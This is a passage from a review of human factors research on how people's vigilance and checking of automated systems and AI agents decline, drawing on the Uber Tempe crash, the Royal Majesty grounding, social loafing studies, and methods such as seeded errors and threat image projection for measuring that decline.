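Her detection rate has fallen by 52.5 points. If she had read every output, time alone would have reduced it by 15 points. But if she was reading only half of them, time reduces it by only 7.5 points, from 45% to 37.5%, because a lapse has no effect on outputs she wasn't going to read. An experimenter who tested only complacent operators would therefore find a small effect of time and might wrongly conclude that long sessions are harmless for everyone.

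This calculation assumes that time affects only how well she reads and that trust affects only how much she reads, but neither assumption is quite true. The students with the drones left more images unopened as time passed, and some students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment opened every reading but paid little attention to it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A camera inside the car had filmed her, which gave the US National Transportation Safety Board unusually good evidence of what she did instead. The board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

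The car had been on public roads for almost 39 minutes, and for the last 19 it had driven itself without interruption. While it was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

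The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. The operator looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and prevent the crash.

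About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She could respond quickly when the car alerted her to a failure. But the system gave no alert of the failure that killed the pedestrian until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. An operator who has learned that the car alerts her when she needs to take over may feel safer looking away, although nothing in the record shows that this operator reasoned that way.

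The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and listed Uber's inadequate measures against complacency as a contributing cause. Supervisors had rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars, and about five months before the crash the company had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

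Dekker's complaint about circular reasoning applies only partly here. The investigators concluded that the operator had neglected the road from camera footage of where she looked throughout the trip, not just from the fact that the car hit someone. They had less evidence about why she looked away. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, which could have made her trust the car or made her bored.

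The crash is a poor example of vigilance declining within one session. The operator's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, which does not exclude a vigilance decrement, but she was streaming a television show for the entire trip and so had little vigilance to lose. If her checking had declined, it had probably done so over the previous months.

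## Why adding people does not always help

About five months before the crash in Tempe, Uber stopped putting a second operator in each test car. A second operator would be a powerful safeguard if the two people missed errors independently. If each missed 30% of an agent's errors, only 9% (30% of 30%) would get past both, and a third independent checker would cut that to 2.7%. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) uses these figures to explain the appeal of double checks, such as having two radiologists read the same mammogram, but warns that people who check the same work are rarely independent.

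Two checkers are independent if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. They stop being independent when they relax for the same reason, perhaps because both have just seen the agent get thirty outputs right. Suppose each person misses 10% of errors when alert and 50% when relaxed, and is relaxed half the time, so each misses 30% overall. If both relax at the same times, 1% of errors get past both of them while they are alert and 25% while they are relaxed. The average is 13%, compared with 9% if they were independent.

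People may also check less because they know someone else is checking. The table shows what happens if this raises each person's miss rate to 45% or 55%. The fourth row assumes that each person misses 25% of errors when alert and 65% when relaxed.

| | Each person misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checkers | 30% | 9% |
| Both relax at the same times | 30% | 13% |
| Each relies somewhat on the other | 45% | 20% |
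| Each relies somewhat on the other, and both relax at the same times | 45% | 24% |
| Each relies heavily on the other | 55% | 30% |

In the last row, two people do no better than one careful person working alone, but each person's catch rate has to fall from 70% to 45% of errors before that happens. After a smaller drop, the second checker still helps. A second checker does not help with errors that neither person has the knowledge to recognise. Two programmers who have never heard of the company's rounding rule will both approve the faulty invoice, however alert they are.

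### Less effort on shared work

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task in a group than one would alone. People pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly when others join in. They can also get worse at monitoring. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to detect brief flashes on a screen. Participants made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

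One possible reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because others share the job. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment with 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams, where diffusion of responsibility helped to explain why people loafed more in larger and more scattered teams. Loafing also tends to be stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague is doing well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. Double checking can easily meet all three conditions. However, the presence of others sometimes makes people work harder, and some make extra effort to compensate for a weak partner.

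In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) tested whether people loaf when they monitor automation together. Participants did several tasks in a simulated chemical plant, including cross-checking an automated process, either alone or with a partner. People with a partner checked so much less that the number of automated decisions checked by at least one member of a pair did not clearly differ from the number that one person checked alone. In a similar experiment with 46 people, those who expected a partner were also more likely to miss a surprise failure. Those who expected feedback on their individual performance checked more than those who did not.

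Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, also found no benefit from a second person. In Skitka's account of the study for NASA, 48 students flew a simulated aircraft alone and 96 flew it in pairs. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and a second person made no measurable difference to either number. If each person independently misses 31% of the unannounced events, a pair should miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six.

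The co-pilots were not quite full second checkers, though, because they had 75 multiplication problems to work on and only the pilot could press the response buttons. The experiment also counted errors but did not measure how closely anyone checked. The result could be due to loafing, or to two people missing the same events because they relied on the same aid.

Double checking worked much better when people had to search images for themselves. In the first of two experiments, Cymek asked 60 people to find the letter E in noisy images that resembled mammograms. Inspectors working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who could not see each other's results found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent inspectors.

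In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector in each pair saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable colleague. The marks stopped in the last quarter of the session. Second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 9 for first inspectors, but they were not measurably quicker than people working alone and found about as many of the unmarked targets. Pairs again found far more than individuals. However, Cymek combined the scores of people who had worked on unconnected computers rather than together, so their misses had little chance to become linked.

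An earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey did find a large drop in checking among second inspectors, who had two other tasks at the same time, though pairs still caught more defects than individuals. Competing work may therefore lead people to depend on a reliable colleague, much as it led Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers to neglect the automated gauges.

The crews may have gained less than the image inspectors because they missed things for a different reason. Someone searching a noisy image can miss a letter by chance, and a second person may look at the right spot for longer. But both members of a crew may have been waiting for the same aid to alert them to the next event.

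### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first inspector with a robot. They analysed results from 42 students who each inspected pictures of 320 circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The boards had 96 defects, 24 in each of four blocks of 80 boards. Some students worked alone. The others received boards on which an industrial robot arm had apparently marked the defects in red, and had to find any it had missed.

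The robot pretended to inspect the boards, and the researchers had chosen the marks in advance. In the first three blocks, the marks covered all 72 defects. In the last block, they covered 19, and the student had to find the other five. The researchers blurred each picture except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so they could record how much of the board each student uncovered and how long it took.

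Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects (85%), while those who worked after the robot found 3.30 (66%). Yet both groups seemed to work equally hard. They uncovered around 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds a board in the first block to about 11 in the last two. Both groups also reported putting a lot of effort into the search, doing a very good job and feeling responsible for the task, with no clear difference in any of the ratings.

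Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. Haste cannot easily explain the misses, because the students who worked alone were just as fast and found more defects. Cymek and colleagues also point to a 2007 study in which most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. But nobody measured attention in the circuit-board experiment, so the inattention is inferred from the missed defects.

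Practice could also explain the gap. By the last block, a typical student working alone had already found more than fifty defects. A student working after the robot had seen 72 marked defects but had never had to find an unmarked one. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, even if they are trying hard. If the robot had missed a few defects in the first block, the students might have kept searching carefully, whether or not they felt part of a team.

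The result is also statistically fragile. The reported p-value of .029 is consistent with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .07. The tests of time and area excluded the last block, when the robot missed defects, so they may not have detected a small drop in effort at that point.

Tiredness is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups worked for about 90 minutes and the students working alone did at least as well on the five late defects as they did overall. But the robot made no early mistakes, so the experiment cannot show whether students would have caught more of its misses at the start.

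Even with these misses, the robot and student together did far better than a student alone. Students working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects, missing around 19. Students working with the robot missed only 1.7 on average, assuming they left its correct marks in place. They would have missed about 0.8 if they had searched as well as the students working alone. Their poorer searching roughly doubled the number of missed defects, but the robot had already found most of the 96.

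### Can a person loaf on a machine?

Cymek and colleagues treat the effect as possible social loafing, but it also looks like complacency. In both cases, a person does less because another checker seems good enough. Loafing in a human group can also involve hiding among colleagues or sharing the blame with them. A student could hardly do either with the robot, because only the student could have caught a defect the robot missed.

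When people know that someone has already checked the work but cannot see the results, they should still loaf because the work is shared, but they should be less complacent because they have no good record to observe. Neither Cymek's image inspectors nor Cymek and Manzey's chemical inspectors reduced their effort when they worked with human partners under these conditions. In a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, people who reviewed a document after someone else spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not if the first reviewer was less reliable. When people check one after the other, much of what looks like loafing may therefore be trust in a good record, and people can come to trust a machine's record as easily as a colleague's.

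The chemical-plant experiments, in which two people monitored the same process, are better evidence of social loafing. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked more, which suggests they cared whether anyone could identify their contribution.

People may loaf less when working with a machine if they have their own visible work to do. In a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, participants filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Their speed and accuracy did not differ between working alone and with a partner, although they tended to report the least effort with the robot.

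Skitka found some evidence that people can hand responsibility to a machine. In another experiment with the simulated aircraft, 40 students had an automated aid and 40 did not. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18. Students who felt the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for errors of omission and 0.66 for errors of commission.

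This resembles diffusion of responsibility, but believing that the aid improved accuracy was almost as strongly correlated with errors. The students also answered these questions after the session, so their answers may reflect how much they had relied on the aid. People evidently can feel that a machine has taken over some of their responsibility, but it is less clear that this feeling reduces their checking more than trust alone would.

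### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 9, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The next night, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the navigation error to a GPS antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after departure.

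Without a satellite signal, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main bridge console. It also flagged its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that flag. The autopilot therefore stopped correcting for wind and current, which pushed the ship west-southwest for about 33 and a half hours.

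Three officers rotated through watches of four hours on and eight hours off, so the fault lasted through all or part of nine watches. If each watch had a 30% chance of missing it, nine independent watches would all miss it about once in 50,000 times. But these watches were far from independent, because all three officers relied on the same receiver.

The ship's master had told the officers to plot the position on a paper chart every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS, so their plots matched the electronic map, which used the same data. The autopilot also had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 meters from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS was also dead reckoning from the same speed and compass data, the two positions were almost identical and the alarm could not detect the fault. Earlier GPS problems had usually set it off, so the officers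 probably took its silence to mean the GPS was working.

Other checks did not depend on the GPS. The ship had a working Loran-C receiver, which calculates a position from radio stations on land. The chief officer said he had compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found a difference of about a mile, but the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two. The crew normally set a depth alarm to sound at less than 3 meters of water under the keel, but investigators found it set to zero, as it would be in port. At its normal setting, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

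At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, but the GPS showed the ship on course, so he assumed that the target was the entrance buoy. When the master phoned to ask about the buoy, the chief officer said that the ship had passed it and that he had detected it on radar, but he did not mention that he had not been able to see it.

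The second officer took over at 8 p.m. About half an hour later, the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but twice told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master left the bridge at about 10:10. A few minutes later, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and the second officer again took no action. The ship ran aground at 10:25.

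The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, along with inadequate training, poor system design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. After three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have thought they did not need a second source of position data. A decline in vigilance during the watch is a weaker explanation. The second officer had slept for about seven hours and taken a two-hour nap, and he ignored the lights within the first hour of his watch. The fault began in the first hour of the voyage, so it was not a late error.

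The NTSB did not mention social loafing, and its evidence cannot show whether any officer checked less because others were also checking. But the master said he had not verified the position himself because his officers had reported seeing both buoys and the map showed the ship on course. The officers had relied on the GPS when they reported the buoys, and the map used it too, so the map could not independently confirm their reports. The master had the GPS and Loran-C checked only after the ship had run aground, and he then learned that the GPS was wrong by at least 15 miles.

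## How the decline is measured

The master of the Royal Majesty learned how poorly his officers had been checking the GPS only after the ship ran aground. An organization can find out sooner by planting known errors, called seeded errors, in the work and recording which ones people catch. Ordinary records can't replace this test because they omit errors that nobody notices. If a programmer reports three mistakes in an afternoon, her manager can't tell whether the agent made three or thirty.

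### Planting errors early and late

To measure a decline within a session, an experimenter plants errors near the beginning and near the end and compares the hit rates. The late errors must be no harder to find than the early ones. For example, half the operators could get a mistake in a tax calculation early and a mistake in a date late, while the other half get the reverse. If the date mistake is harder to find, it lowers the late hit rate for one half and the early hit rate for the other, so the averages stay comparable.

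A hit rate alone cannot show whether operators have become less able to see errors or less willing to report them, so the experimenter also counts false alarms. False alarms are harder to count in code review, because a reviewer may have good reasons to object to a change that works, such as an unclear variable name. Response times also matter, because an operator who catches every error but takes five minutes over the early ones and fifteen over the late ones has become worse at the job.

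Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes an experiment of this kind with 71 airport security officers. Each officer inspected X-ray images of cabin baggage in two one-hour sessions, several weeks apart. One bag in eight contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and half the bags did in the other. The images came in twelve blocks, which different officers saw in different orders. The test moved to a new block every five minutes, and only the first 24 images in each block counted, because even the slowest officers had time to finish those.

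During the hour, the officers changed how readily they reported a threat, but they did not get worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. After the first 20 minutes, they raised fewer false alarms when threats were rare and more when threats were common. Fatigue is unlikely to cause opposite changes, so the officers were probably learning how many threats to expect.

The experiment also showed a weakness in d′, the usual measure of sensitivity. By that measure, the officers were better at finding threats when threats were rare, even though they spent less time on each image. Buser found this implausible. The formula for d′ assumes that errors and correct items leave equally varied impressions, but dangerous bags seem to vary more than harmless ones, so Buser used a related measure that allows for the difference. A researcher who uses d′ without checking this assumption can mistake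 a change in people's readiness to report for a change in what they can see.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used seeded errors in live work for at least two decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again with the projected image removed. If the officer instead clears the bag without noticing the projected threat, the system records a miss.

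Airports typically insert fake threats into the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. They do this partly to make threats less rare, since people miss a larger share of rare targets, and partly to measure each officer's performance. In the European Union, officers whose hit rate falls below a set level must take extra training.

Luck affects the scores because some projected threats are much easier to spot than others. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 projected threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, good enough for comparing groups.

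A standard formula predicts how reliability grows with more data, and it fitted the airport's records well. If some number of projected threats gives a reliability of r, then k times as many give

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Doubling the number of projected threats an officer sees from 100 to 200 raises the score's reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 400. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the officer, such as compulsory retraining. At this airport, 2.9% of images contained a projected threat, so an officer had to inspect about 3,400 bags to see 100 projected threats.

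Measuring a decline in one person takes even more data. Suppose an officer catches 80 of 100 projected threats early in her sessions and 70 of 100 late in them. The 95% margin of error on the ten-point difference is about 12 points, so the drop may be due to chance.

The scores are also less informative when the threats are too easy. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared 333 officers' hit rates on odd and even days. Even after seven months, the correlation was only 0.33, probably because almost all the officers caught almost every threat. With a harder set of images for checked baggage, the correlation reached 0.70 within a month. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years, and the number of projected threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from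 93 to 189. The officers may have become more skilled, or they may have begun to recognise repeated images.

A high score may overstate the share of real weapons an officer would catch. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 projected images. The officers judged 34% unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Threats like these are probably easier to spot than a well-hidden bomb.

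Officers' scores on projected threats do seem to reflect how well they detect real ones. Airports also run covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these tests with the officers' scores on projected threats. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But officers caught 79% of the smuggled items on average, a lower share than for projected ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing officers, or for following them over time, than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

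For cabin baggage, the system cannot measure false alarms properly. When an officer reports a threat and the software has not added one, the bag may still contain a real knife or a forbidden bottle of water. Hofer and Schwaninger found that officers' rates of such reports ranged from 0% to 19%. Some officers with high hit rates may have been more willing to report a threat. Systems for checked baggage can avoid this problem by showing stored images of whole bags, including harmless ones, because the officers there don't see the real luggage.

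GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in May 2016 that American airports had not been sending complete results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration was therefore less able to use the results to improve training.

Two studies have used projected threats to look for a decline during a shift. Buser reports that a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez found that the hit rate fell by two percentage points during sessions of up to half an hour, but only when officers were inspecting more than 5.4 images a minute. Buser's own four-month field study compared officers who could screen for up to an hour with officers who kept to the usual 20 minutes. The hit rate again fell with time only when officers were working fast. Officers also became quicker and rejected fewer bags as time passed, which suggests they became more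 reluctant to report threats.

The field study may underestimate the decline over a full hour. Officers in the longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, so the last few minutes of data came only from people who felt able to go on.

### Separating the agent from the clock

The X-ray machines at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied had no automatic explosives detection for the officers to rely on. When operators do have an agent, a fall in their hit rate could come from fatigue, reliance on the agent, or both. An experimenter can separate these effects by adding a group that does the same work without the agent. The invented figures below show how the comparison works.

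| | Errors caught early | Errors caught late | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Without the agent | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

People without the agent lose 10 points, which must come from time spent working or something else that changes during the session. People with the agent lose 25. If time affects both groups equally, the other 15 points are due to the agent.

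An experimenter needs a lot of data to detect this difference reliably. The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance. This means that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times in five, and would report a difference one time in twenty if there were none. Each of the four hit rates in the table adds some random error, which depends on p(1 − p), where p is the hit rate. The number of seeded errors needed for each hit rate is

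n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.85(0.15) + 0.60(0.40) + 0.85(0.15) + 0.75(0.25)] ÷ 0.15²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The sum in square brackets is 0.6825, so n is about 240, and the whole experiment needs about 960 seeded errors. With 24 seeded errors for each hit rate, the margin of error would be about 33 points either way, far too wide to detect a 15-point effect.

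The formula treats the seeded errors as independent, but errors that the same person reviews are not. Someone having a bad afternoon may miss all the late ones. Thirty people who each see eight early errors and eight late ones therefore provide much better evidence than three people who each see eighty of each.

Measuring the decline in code review takes many sessions. If a session has forty changes and the experimenter plants an error in one change in twenty, each session provides one early error and one late one. The experimenter then has to run 240 sessions with the agent and 240 without. Planting more errors per session would save time, but it would make the agent look unreliable, and operators might then stop relying on it in the way the experimenter wants to study.

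Choosing a task for the unaided comparison group is also difficult. If the programmers in that group write the code themselves, they do a different job and make different mistakes. If they review the same changes but believe that a colleague wrote them, they may come to trust the colleague, much as people do when they check work after a reliable human inspector. The experiment then measures how trust in an agent differs from trust in a person, which is not the original question.

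Even a well-chosen comparison shows only the overall effect of having the agent, and trust is just one part of that effect. Operators with an agent may also miss errors because they are bored, as drivers in automated cars seem to be, or because they get less practice at finding them. To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter could give everyone the same agent but lead some people to expect more errors from it, as Bowden and colleagues did with air traffic automation.

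Comparing declines can also miss reliance that is present from the start. If people with the agent catch 70% of errors early and 60% late, while people without it catch 85% early and 75% late, both groups decline by 10 percentage points, but those with the agent miss 15 percentage points more of the errors throughout the session.

### Learning, deadlines and suspicion

Operators may get better at finding errors with practice, which can hide a decline. Late errors may be harder to find even after careful matching, for instance because understanding them requires remembering earlier changes. People may also rush to finish before a deadline, or try harder when the end is near, as the students supervising drones seem to have done in their last 15 minutes. All of this affects people with and without an agent, so comparing the two groups removes much of the problem.

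In the circuit-board experiment, the students who worked alone had more practice at finding unmarked defects than those who worked after the robot, so comparing the two groups doesn't fully isolate the effect of relying on the robot.

Suspicion is harder to control for, because only people with an agent can become suspicious of it. Someone who notices a seeded error early in the session may check more closely afterwards, as Reichenbach and colleagues' engineering students did when they saw their aid fail. The early errors would then reduce the late decline that the experimenter wants to measure. One solution is to give each person errors in only one part of the session, as Molloy and Parasuraman did with their single failures. But then the experimenter cannot compare each person's early and late performance, and needs more people to average out individual differences.

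Operators may also work out that someone is testing them, especially if the errors look artificial. Airport officers know about the projected threats, which may keep them more alert. But Buser and colleagues warn that officers who rarely meet a real threat may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that nothing was projected onto it. In live programming work, somebody would also have to remove every seeded error the reviewer missed before it reached a customer.

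### Measuring checking without planting errors

Seeding errors takes a lot of work, so researchers often measure something else that they expect to change when people check less. The most direct substitute is recording how much of the necessary information an operator looks at. To check change thirty-four in the invented session, the programmer had to see both the new invoice code and the company's rounding rule. If her computer's log shows that she opened neither, she cannot have checked the change properly. She may still have missed the mistake after opening both, like the engineering students who accepted a wrong diagnosis after opening every reading they needed.

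The amount of information sampled can therefore show that someone skipped a check, but not that they checked carefully. Using this measure also requires deciding in advance what a full check involves. That was easy for the simulated life-support system, where each fault had a fixed set of relevant readings. It is harder for code, since an experienced programmer may be able to rule out a mistake after reading two lines.

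#### Gaze

An eye tracker can record where people look even when they don't click. In experiments that Merritt and colleagues reviewed, operators who missed an automated system's failures spent less time looking at the relevant part of the screen than operators who caught them. But people can look at something without taking it in, just as they can click on it without taking it in.

Researchers have also tried to use eye movements to detect a loss of attention before it causes a mistake. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had twelve people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway. The display showed an aircraft's altitude, speed, heading and flap position, which all fluctuated slightly. Every 8 to 92 seconds, one of them changed by a larger amount, and the participant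 had to judge whether it had moved in the same direction as the last large change.

People responded more slowly after a long wait, and before those responses they moved their eyes less often and kept them in one place for longer. As the session went on, by contrast, people blinked more often and for longer, and their eyes rested on each spot for less time. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, although this result became uncertain when the analysis allowed for differences between people.

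Ficarella and colleagues interpret the increase in blinking over the session as a sign of falling vigilance. The blinks may show that people were getting tired, but about 90% of responses were correct, with no clear change over the session, and people did not become slower. A statistical model that used eye movements and blinks to distinguish each person's slow responses from their fast ones was right 56% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Blink length was one of its three most useful features.

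The experiment cannot show whether eye movements predict missed changes, because the researchers excluded the roughly one-tenth of changes to which people gave no answer. Some of those people may have been thinking about the previous change, but others may not have seen the new one, which is the kind of failure that matters most when an agent makes an error.

#### Reaction times and brain signals

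Another approach is to give people a small extra task, such as pressing a button when they hear a certain tone, and measure how quickly they respond. A slow response may mean that a person is drowsy or that she is concentrating hard on the agent's work. The extra task can also change her attention, either by relieving boredom or by distracting her from the agent.

Brain signals can add information about how much attention people pay to tones played while they drive. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, twenty people drove a simulator for six stretches of five or six minutes each, three by hand and three with automation. They listened for occasional high tones among low ones while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers measured a response that appears roughly a third of a second after a tone and tends to be larger when a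 person pays more attention to it.

The drivers' response to the tones was smaller with automation and also shrank as the session went on. Each person drove with and without automation, in a random order, so the researchers could largely separate the effect of automation from the effect of time. They measured attention to tones but gave the drivers no errors to catch, so the results don't show whether a weaker response leads to more misses.

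In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) used brain signals to measure vigilance in air traffic controllers, whose job is to supervise. They first identified signal patterns that changed as 13 students became less vigilant during a reaction-time test. They then recorded ten professional controllers in two simulated 45-minute scenarios based on real traffic at Munich airport. In one scenario, automation handled most of the tasks. The researchers could classify changes in the controllers' vigilance with up to 84% accuracy, and slightly less accurately with only two electrodes.

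A system that recognises low vigilance may not be able to predict when a controller will miss a conflict between two aircraft. Even with 84% accuracy, it might give too many false warnings to be useful. If a controller is inattentive for a tenth of the time, and the system identifies both attention and inattention correctly 84% of the time, it gives a correct warning in 8.4% of checks and a false one in 14.4%, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

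The students' reaction-time test was the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people press a key as soon as a signal appears at an unpredictable moment. A response that takes more than half a second usually counts as a lapse. The full test takes ten minutes, and shorter versions take five or three. It is the standard behavioural measure of how tiredness affects sustained attention, and it reliably distinguishes sleep-deprived people from rested ones.

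The psychomotor vigilance test is hard to use while people are supervising something. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* notes that a controller who gives the test several minutes of undivided attention cannot also watch the aircraft. Some organizations therefore use it between tasks. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, studied air medical crews who gave themselves a three-minute version at different points in their duty schedule. The threshold for failing was twelve errors, counting both lapses and presses that came too early.

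The psychomotor vigilance task measures alertness, not trust, so a well-rested programmer who approves every change unread could get an excellent score. This makes the test useful alongside seeded errors. If an operator misses more errors late in the day but reacts as quickly as she did in the morning, tiredness is a less likely explanation. However, a short, brisk test may wake up someone who has been bored for hours.

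#### What people report about themselves

Questionnaires are the cheapest measure, and some are designed to predict who will become complacent. On the original complacency-potential scale, from the 1990s, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." The scale mostly measures trust in particular technologies, some of which, such as video recorders, have almost disappeared.

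Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation when there is a lot to do, and tested them on 475 people online. The answers fell into two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about the importance of monitoring it. Only the answers about monitoring were related to how often people said they would check an automated system in imaginary situations. Their correlation with complacency was −0.42, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in complacency between people.

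That is a moderate relationship between two sets of answers from the same questionnaire, and nobody in the study monitored a real system. People who like to think of themselves as careful may have given careful-sounding answers to both. The scale also measures a lasting attitude, so even a perfect version could only help predict who might stop checking, not show when they did.

Surveys of people's actual work have a similar problem. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey about AI-assisted programming, only 25% of the 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. The more carefully respondents said they read, the less often they said they had accepted code that later turned out to have bugs (a correlation of −0.53). Careful reading may well prevent such mistakes, but the survey may not measure the benefit accurately. It would understate the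 benefit if careless readers failed to discover some of the bugs they had accepted, and overstate it if respondents adjusted their answers to seem consistent.

How people feel during a long session can also be a poor guide to how well they perform. In Buser's laboratory experiment, officers who worked for an hour without breaks reported more distress than those who had breaks, but found threats just as well.

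### Attention checks and work logs

Programming tools record much of what their users do, so researchers can use them to measure checking without cameras or electrodes. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, combined such records with a simple kind of seeded error. They built a code-completion tool, which suggests the next line of a program as a person types, and asked students in a first-year course to use it for up to an hour on one programming problem. The analysis covered 55 students.

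The tool occasionally offered a line that did not fit what the student was trying to do. For example, it might suggest decreasing a counter by one when the student needed to increase it. The researchers called these lines attention checks and did not tell the students about them beforehand. A student who accepted such a line failed the check.

Students who more often accepted suggestions by pressing the Tab key also failed more of the checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Much of this correlation is built into the measure, because a student who accepts every suggestion must fail every check, while one who ignores every suggestion must pass them all, even without reading any. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that frequent acceptance is a sign of poor attention.

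A better measure would compare how people treat good and bad suggestions. If one student accepts 80% of the good suggestions and 30% of the bad ones, while another accepts 20% of both, the second fails fewer checks, but only the first can tell good suggestions from bad. Airports need to know an officer's false alarm rate as well as the hit rate for the same reason.

The time students spent before acting on a suggestion was a much weaker guide. Students who took longer tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was only −0.26, which could be chance in a group of this size. Time is also hard to interpret, because an expert may reject a bad line at a glance while a beginner stares at it without understanding. Students who failed more checks did not do clearly worse on the programming problem itself, perhaps because they could correct a bad line later. Hutchison and colleagues did not compare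 checks from early and late in the hour, so their experiment provides no evidence of a decline, though its method could be used to measure one.

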